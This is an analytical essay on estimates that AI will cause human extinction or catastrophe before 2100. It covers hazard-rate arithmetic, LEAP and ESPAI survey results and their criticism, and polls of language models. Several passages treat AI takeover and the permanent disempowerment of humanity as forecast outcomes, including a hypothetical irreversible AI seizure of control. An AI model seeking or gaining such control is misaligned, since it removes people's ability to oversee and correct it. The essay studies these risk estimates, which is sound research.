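A constant annual risk is a reasonable assumption for a danger such as an asteroid impact, which is about as likely this year as it was in 1900, but a poor one for AI, because the technology keeps changing. Evan Hubinger's 10% for the next decade reflects his fear of superintelligence, not of existing models, so it makes no sense to spread it evenly over those ten years, let alone the rest of the century. Doing so would give a risk of about 1% a year, or more than 50% by 2100.

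When the yearly risks differ, the total is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

An annual risk of 0.51% for one decade, with no risk in the other 64 years, gives the same 5% total risk as an annual risk of 0.07% for all 74 years.

Many people who worry about AI expect something like the dangerous decade. When very capable AI first appears, its developers will depend on safety methods untested on a system that strong. If the methods fail badly, a catastrophe may come soon. If they work, people will have learned how to control such systems, and later years should be safer. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group put nearly all of the risk before 2100, which fits this pattern.

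The risk might not peak early and then fall. Each new generation of AI would be untested, and misuse gets easier as more people obtain powerful models. The sceptics in the same study put more risk in the century after 2100 than in the years before it.

### Multiplying arrival by conditional risk

If the danger comes almost entirely from very capable AI, the earlier formula for conditional probability reduces to roughly a product:

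P(catastrophe before 2100) ≈ P(such AI before 2100) × P(catastrophe before 2100 given such AI).

The most detailed recent estimates of when such AI will arrive come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from computer science, economics, policy and the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

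The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the institute's eighth survey wave, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

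Suppose someone agreed with the experts' median answer to every question, and also thought that the arrival of AGI carries a one-off risk of immediate catastrophe, set here at 10% purely for illustration.

| Deadline | Chance of AGI by then | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2% |
| 2050 | 40% | 4% |
| 2065 | 60% | 6% |
| 2100 | 80% | 8% |

Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2039, and who agrees that the conditional risk is 10%, gets a total of 10% for every deadline in the table. That is five times the first person's figure for 2039, but only 1.25 times their figure for 2100. A 2100 deadline therefore removes most of the effect of disagreeing about timing. The total passes 5% once the conditional risk is above 6.25% for someone who gives AGI an 80% chance, or above 5% for someone certain of AGI.

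Timing matters more if the risk continues after AGI arrives. A risk of 0.2% a year from AGI's arrival until 2100 adds up to 13% if AGI arrives in 2030, 9.5% if it arrives in 2050 and 2% if it arrives in 2090. Early arrival also leaves governments and researchers less time to prepare, which could raise the yearly risk.

Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder, expects a form of AGI much sooner. Digg reported in November 2026, in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, that Legg put the chance at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. By minimal AGI, Legg means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a much lower bar than LEAP's. The conditional risk and the arrival date have to refer to the same kind of AI, so it would be a mistake for anyone who, like Hubinger, thinks the main danger comes from superintelligence to multiply the 65% by the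 illustrative 10% and get 6.5% before 2028. The LEAP question also doesn't measure arrival directly. It asks experts to forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the technology arrives.

Recent experience suggests that the panel's dates are too late. The institute also asked about a METR benchmark that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In spring 2026 the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of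 the public in 2037.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. This casts some doubt on the LEAP panel's forecasts, because Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the vast majority of them fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

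The panel has come to expect somewhat faster progress. In its first and eighth waves, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026 experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%. That level would presumably include an AI catastrophe, but it could also include a very good outcome.

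### What "before 2100" means for a slow catastrophe

A catastrophe may take decades. Suppose AI systems gain irreversible control in 2090, people go on living much as before, and the last of them die in 2115. This catastrophe happened before 2100 if a forecaster dates it by the loss of control, but not if they date it by the deaths.

The difference can be large enough to matter for a 5% threshold. If a takeover would kill everyone 20 years later, the deaths come before 2100 only if the takeover comes before 2080. With a takeover risk of 0.1% a year in the 2080s and 2090s, dating the catastrophe from the loss of control instead of the deaths adds about two percentage points. If everyone would die within a few months of the takeover, the choice of date makes almost no difference.

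Forecasters should distinguish the date when humanity's fate might be settled from the date of any deaths. Paul Christiano's warning of a near-term loss of control, which Chivers reported in September 2026, concerns only the first. Such a loss could happen in 2028 with nearly everyone still alive in 2040.

For policy, the date when people lose control is more useful than the date of the deaths, because nobody could prevent the deaths once control was lost. But the loss of control is harder to observe, because it may not happen in any particular year if people hand over one decision after another to AI. Two historians who agreed about every event might still choose dates 30 years apart.

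"Destroying humanity before 2100" most naturally means that the destruction itself happens before 2100. Extinction counts if the last people die before then. An unrecoverable collapse only has to start before then, as in the 2023 study. A forecaster who also counts a takeover before 2100 that kills people later should give the probability of that scenario separately.

### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

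In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause a global catastrophe under different scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. A global catastrophe here means one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table combines the experts' medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* with their medians for the same outcome when the institute specified no scenario.

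| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the median forecast by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel attributed this to fast progress leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

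The hazard formula shows when the median expert expects the danger. In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. In the slow scenario, it is about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.02% afterwards. The risk falls after 2050 in both scenarios, but when the institute specified no scenario, it is nearly flat, at 0.07%, 0.09% and 0.06% for the same three periods. Experts may still expect the danger to be concentrated in one period, because a forecaster who expects one dangerous decade but doesn't know which has to spread the risk over many years, and a group median can hide peaks that its members put at different dates.

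AI that progresses slowly until 2030 could still reach AGI in 2045, so the 2% must include some risk from a late arrival. Suppose the chance of AGI before 2100 is still 70% after a slow start. Then an overall risk of 2% implies a risk of at most about 3% if AGI arrives, compared with 10% in the rapid scenario, where something like AGI would already exist by 2030. On these numbers, the median expert thinks AI that comes later is much safer. Deliberately slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the same amount, because a world in which progress turns out slow may differ in other ways too.

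The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10% when the institute specified no scenario, and at 15% when it specified rapid AI progress. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some panelists who gave AI a large share thought it would play a part in almost any catastrophe. Others treated dangers such as nuclear war as largely separate from AI.

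Forecasters consider smaller disasters far more likely. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. The sources they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

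These forecasts allow for the warnings that some panelists expect. A government might also act before any disaster. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

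The pace of progress also affected forecasts of harms that kill few people or none. For 2031, the median expert expected the FBI to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, an increase of only 52%. With rapid progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. A lasting AI-assisted dictatorship could cause extreme suffering, but it would count toward the 10% in the table only if it also killed people on an enormous scale.

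The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook puts a similar question to AI models and takes the median forecast of four leading ones, which in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The median risk of a global catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The yearly risk rises to almost 0.3% between 2031 and 2050 and then halves, a much clearer peak than in the human experts' medians. Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also had each model assume unusually fast progress over the next six months, defined as a benchmark score that the model had forecast only a 25% chance of exceeding. The median risk by 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42.

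### How much weight rapid progress needs

Suppose the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, and write w for the probability of rapid progress. With the experts' medians for 2100, the total is

10% × w + 2% × (1 − w) = 2% + 8% × w.

The total passes 5% when w is above 37.5%. It is 6% at w = 50% and can be at most 10%. For a 2050 deadline, the same calculation gives 1% + 4% × w, which reaches 5% only if rapid progress is certain.

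The sum is valid for one person's probabilities, but the medians may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 4% | 4.4% |
| Median of the column | 40% | 10% | 2% | 4.8% |

Combining the three medians gives 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2%, or 5.2%, which is above the 5% threshold, but the median of the totals is 4.8%, which is below it. The experts' direct answers, given with no scenario specified, are therefore better evidence of what they think overall. The median of those answers was 5%, so at least half of the experts gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less.

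The outcome is also less severe than the destruction of humanity, since the survivors might recover. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median for extinction by AI was a quarter of their median for a global catastrophe. At that ratio, the 10% for rapid progress would become 2.5%, and the probability of extinction alone could not exceed 5% for any value of w. However, the ratio comes from a different group of people four years earlier, and the LEAP question leaves out peaceful takeovers and suffering without mass death.

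### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. It reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress. These figures seemed to supply a value for w, but the question had not asked how likely each scenario was.

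A forecast of the vote share for a scenario can differ from the probability the forecaster gives that scenario. One forecaster might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it, so the average share they expect is 23%. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. They would also answer 23%, despite giving rapid progress no chance. The first forecaster might even answer 0%, if they report the single most likely result instead of the average.

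Critics raised this problem in November 2025, and by early December the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It had already agreed to clarify that panelists were choosing the best match from three descriptions and did not have to expect every detail to come true. One of the researchers defended the question itself because the institute can compare the answers with the panel's actual vote in 2030 and reward accuracy.

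The critics also thought the slow scenario was too fast. It included household robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected almost no progress had no better option. Other people thought the scenario was too slow, saying that AI had already reached it in 2025.

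If a reader still treats the 23% as the probability of rapid progress and assigns the other 77% to slow progress, the total risk by 2100 is 3.8%. That calculation ignores moderate progress, which received 49% of the vote. The risk with moderate progress would have to be about 4.4% for the weighted average of the three scenarios to match the experts' direct answer of 5%. The vote shares are from 2025, before most of the surprises that Todd describes, and the 10% risk for rapid progress deserves more weight if rapid progress now seems more likely.

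## Surveys of AI researchers and the source of the 5% figure

The LEAP experts' median of 5% for a global catastrophe by 2100 matches a figure that goes back to at least 2008. In July of that year, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The median for extinction was also 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars together, 2% for the worst engineered pandemic and 19% for any cause.

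This question had a 2100 deadline and covered only extinction, so it was more precise than many later ones. But the respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people responded. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could have lowered the medians.

Participants gave a median of 5% both for superintelligent AI killing at least a billion people and for it causing human extinction. For the worst natural pandemic, the medians were 5% for a billion deaths and 0.05% for extinction. The typical participant apparently thought that an AI disaster on that scale would kill everyone, while a pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors. The experts in the 2022 XPT, by contrast, considered a global catastrophe from AI much more likely than extinction.

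### The ESPAI rounds of 2016 and 2022

The 5% figure became widely known through the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. In the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences.

One question in every published round concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five outcomes to show how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

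In the 2016 survey, the median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the next round ran from June to August 2022, and 738 of about 4,271 invited researchers replied, a response rate of 17%. The median was again 5%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0% and 48% gave at least 10%. Only about 27% gave an answer in between, so the median fell between two large groups that disagreed and did not reflect a common opinion in the field.

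The question has no deadline, and respondents answer it assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. It is also vague about what "extremely bad" includes. AI Impacts therefore gave some respondents in 2022 one of two new questions about extinction or a similar loss of human power, and added a third version in 2023.

### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In its emails, it described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

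AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) began with a small experiment on payment. On 11 October, AI Impacts invited two random groups of 1,003 people each and offered only one group a $50 reward. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. It invited the rest on 15 October, sent several reminders and closed the survey on 24 October.

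2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of them reached the end. The survey took about 16 minutes. It was short because each person saw only a random selection of the questions, which also let AI Impacts compare different wordings of the same question on similar groups of people.

Almost everyone answered the question with five outcomes. The table compares the results with those of 2022.

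| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Extremely good | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. They found that 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

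Towards the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and then named a cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the results for these questions and for the extremely bad outcome.

| Cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
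|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI, extremely bad impact in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median probability that human inability to control AI would cause the outcome was 10%, twice the 5% median for AI advances causing it in any way. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. In 2022, when the medians were the same, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance or the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

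The doubling overstates the difference between the two sets of answers. Few people choose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median moves from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents give 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did so for the general question and 51% for the question about control. A four-point difference could easily be chance in a single round, but the same pattern in two rounds makes chance a weaker explanation.

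The 100-year limit made little difference to the answers. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger will come within a century, or may have paid little attention to the limit. The period also runs until 2123, so some of the 5% is risk from after 2100.

### Why a median of 5% is not the same as "above 5%"

As with the LEAP experts, a median of exactly 5% does not mean that most respondents think the risk is above 5%.

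The published results give a range for the share of respondents who put the risk above 5%. The lower limit is the share who answered at least 10%, and the upper limit is 50% when the median answer is 5%. The range was 47% to 50% for the general extinction question, 41% to 50% for the question with the 100-year limit, and 38% to 50% for the extremely bad outcome. A majority answered above 5% only on the question about control, and that majority was narrow.

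Most respondents put the risk at 5% or higher on all four wordings of the question, but most put it above 5% on only one. The difference comes from those who answered exactly 5%, and some of them may not have meant it so precisely, since many respondents prefer round numbers.

News reports usually left out this distinction. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as if the researchers had agreed on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, instead gives the 14.4% mean from the question with the 100-year limit. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large probabilities. Both figures come from the same survey, though readers could easily think otherwise.

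Both publications also call the outcome extinction, although the question included permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace acknowledged in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. She saw some evidence that extinction accounted for only a small part, because several respondents named other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers often say that other dangers worry them more. If "destroying humanity" means extinction or unrecoverable collapse, the typical respondent's probability could therefore be well below 5%.

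### The people who did not reply

The most common objection is that worried researchers may have been more eager to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys probably attract people who get little email or want to be heard, and therefore skew toward junior researchers.

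Grace replies that most people could not have known extinction would come up, because the invitation did not mention it and the first reference was on the third page. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but many of them probably left before that page. Almost nobody dropped out later. Even if the 5% who left early had been the least worried people in the sample, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

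This deals well with people who started the survey and gave up, but they were few compared with the 85% who never took part. Of those who replied, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 49% of the others would have done the same, the share among everyone invited would be almost exactly half. A gap of a little over nine points between the two groups would therefore be enough to bring the true median below 5%, but the gap would have to be far larger for concern to be confined to a fringe.

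Grace and colleagues looked for such a gap by comparing public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who had not, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which supports Mitchell's guess about junior people. But seniority made little difference to opinions. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Among those with more than 20 years in their field, the share was 48%.

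People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and their median for the extinction questions was 10%, twice that of Europeans and North Americans. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate. This kind of check can't detect people who avoided the survey because of their opinions if they otherwise resembled those who took part.

Grace's best evidence on that point comes from respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". Studying the subject might have made them more worried, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

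According to the paper's appendix, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a more than 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. Together these two groups would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave at least 10%, leaving almost none among the 970 or so other people who answered the question. The 71% is therefore probably a mistake and isn't reliable evidence on this question.

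### Leading questions and the organisers' ties

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be able to do by then.

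Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the question with five outcomes, but the three extinction questions do not make that assumption, and their medians were no lower. Van Erven is right that the questions barely specify how disaster would happen. But the question about losing control of AI, the most specific of the three extinction questions, received the highest estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered them.

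The order of the questions could also have made people think about danger, but AI Impacts varied it. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The invitation's links to earlier rounds of the survey may be a bigger problem, because anyone who opened the 2022 page could find the 5% median in its summary of results. Grace doubts that many people read that far.

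Other critics point to the organisers' funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI an existential threat. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the field's agenda.

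Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone, because such work is easy to fund, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written a well-known set of counterarguments to the case for AI risk. These points are a reasonable defence against the charge of adjusting results to suit donors, but a weaker one against the worry that people who share an outlook will choose similar questions.

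A 2019 survey suggests that the organisers' outlook doesn't determine the median estimate. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 ESPAI, ran it with other colleagues. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. The respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run impact was 2%. Zhang and colleagues published this result in 2022, and AI Impacts warns that they had changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many of the questions. Similar researchers may therefore answer 2% instead of 5% because of changes in the survey that few readers of a headline would notice.

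### Experts in AI who are not experts in forecasting

Grace and colleagues agree with one of the main criticisms, that knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Their own results also give reasons to doubt the forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

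The form of the question also affected the forecasts for HLMI. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. People whose forecasts depend this much on the form of the question probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

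Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the question carefully, and AI Impacts did not ask them to defend their numbers. Grace grants that the forecasts are rough but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey disproves this. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of thousands of informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

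Her first reason is the stronger one, because surveys can measure opinions. This one shows that a large share of published AI researchers think the risk is serious, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the actual risk is 3% or 8%.

The most quoted estimate of AI risk is also getting old, as it comes from October 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum for a more recent survey than the existing ones, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". She again described them as coming soon in October 2025, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

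### What other groups answer

Surveys of other groups have produced very different numbers, partly because the questions and the people differ.

| Group | Date | Answers | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS and ICML (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | 524 | HLMI has an extremely bad impact | 2% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
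| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at Harvard, before a talk | March 2026 | 89 | the ESPAI outcome, if AI companies face little interference | 40% to 60% |
| Language models | November 2026 | 241 | the ESPAI outcome | 10% |

Some surveys of computer scientists did not ask for a probability. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. Both results are compatible with a median of 5%, since a person can be optimistic overall and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

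The AI safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for prominent people working on existential risks. Their mean estimate was 34%, and half gave between 14% and 50%. Nobody gave less than 5%. The question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

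A high median is unsurprising among people who chose to work on these risks. The organisers had also invited people from a fairly narrow circle. One attendee estimated that this group represented about 30% of thinking on the subject and warned that such polls mostly amplify already prominent voices. The leaders may still be right, but the survey can't separate what they learned in the field from what they believed when they entered it.

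*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

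Respondents chose from seven ranges of probability. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards. The average rose by less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. Of those who did, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

Prior knowledge made a clear difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the case weak. The newcomers' answers do show how much a single evening can change an estimate, though some newcomers may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

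The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional on governments doing little. The survey is therefore useful mainly as evidence about how people change their minds.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces a chart from a 2025 survey by Field, who asked people in different careers when humanity should build AGI, with options ranging from never to as fast as possible. The answer depends on values as well as on the size of the risk, so two people who agree that the risk is 5% may disagree about whether it is worth taking.

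### Language models as respondents

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general ESPAI extinction question, word for word. Each model had to give a probability, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access.

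The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. Estimates from the middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while those from the middle 90% of the 1,321 human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. 88% of the models' answers gave loss of human control as the most likely cause.

The 241 judgements agree closely, but they are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including the survey, news coverage of it and many other published estimates. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. If so, the agreement reflects the models' shared sources more than the size of the risk.

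The models' 10% estimate lies between the ESPAI median of 5% and mean of 16.2% for this question, so they were not simply repeating the survey result. Public figures also often give 10%. A model could easily produce that number by blending everything in its training data on the subject, without evaluating any of the arguments.

Two of Kauk's findings might suggest that the models do more than repeat what they have read. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's answer rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed models' best estimates but raised the upper end of their ranges. More capable models may better understand what AI can do, but they may also remember more of what alarmed experts have written, which would produce the same pattern.

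Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although AI had become much more capable. Their estimates were closer together than those of older models, which Kauk thinks could come from better-grounded judgement, but also from more shared training data or similar alignment methods.

Developers could help separate these explanations by training a model on text with all published estimates of AI risk removed, then asking it the same question. If its answer was still about 10%, the number could not have come from copying those estimates, though it might reflect the general tone of what people write about AI. Until someone does this, counting the models' 10% alongside the human surveys risks counting the same opinions twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts have the same problem, since the models behind them were probably trained on many of the same estimates.

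## How the answer format and the averaging rule move the number

The surveys that produced medians of 5% and 10% asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people can give very different answers when asked to express the same belief as odds.

Alongside the XPT, its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the project with the institute. The graduates first gave their probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

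| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples. Both medians are close to the probability of the rarest of the three examples above, so the examples may explain much of the change. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested separating the two effects by showing some people very rare events with their chances written as percentages, and others fairly common events with their chances written as odds.

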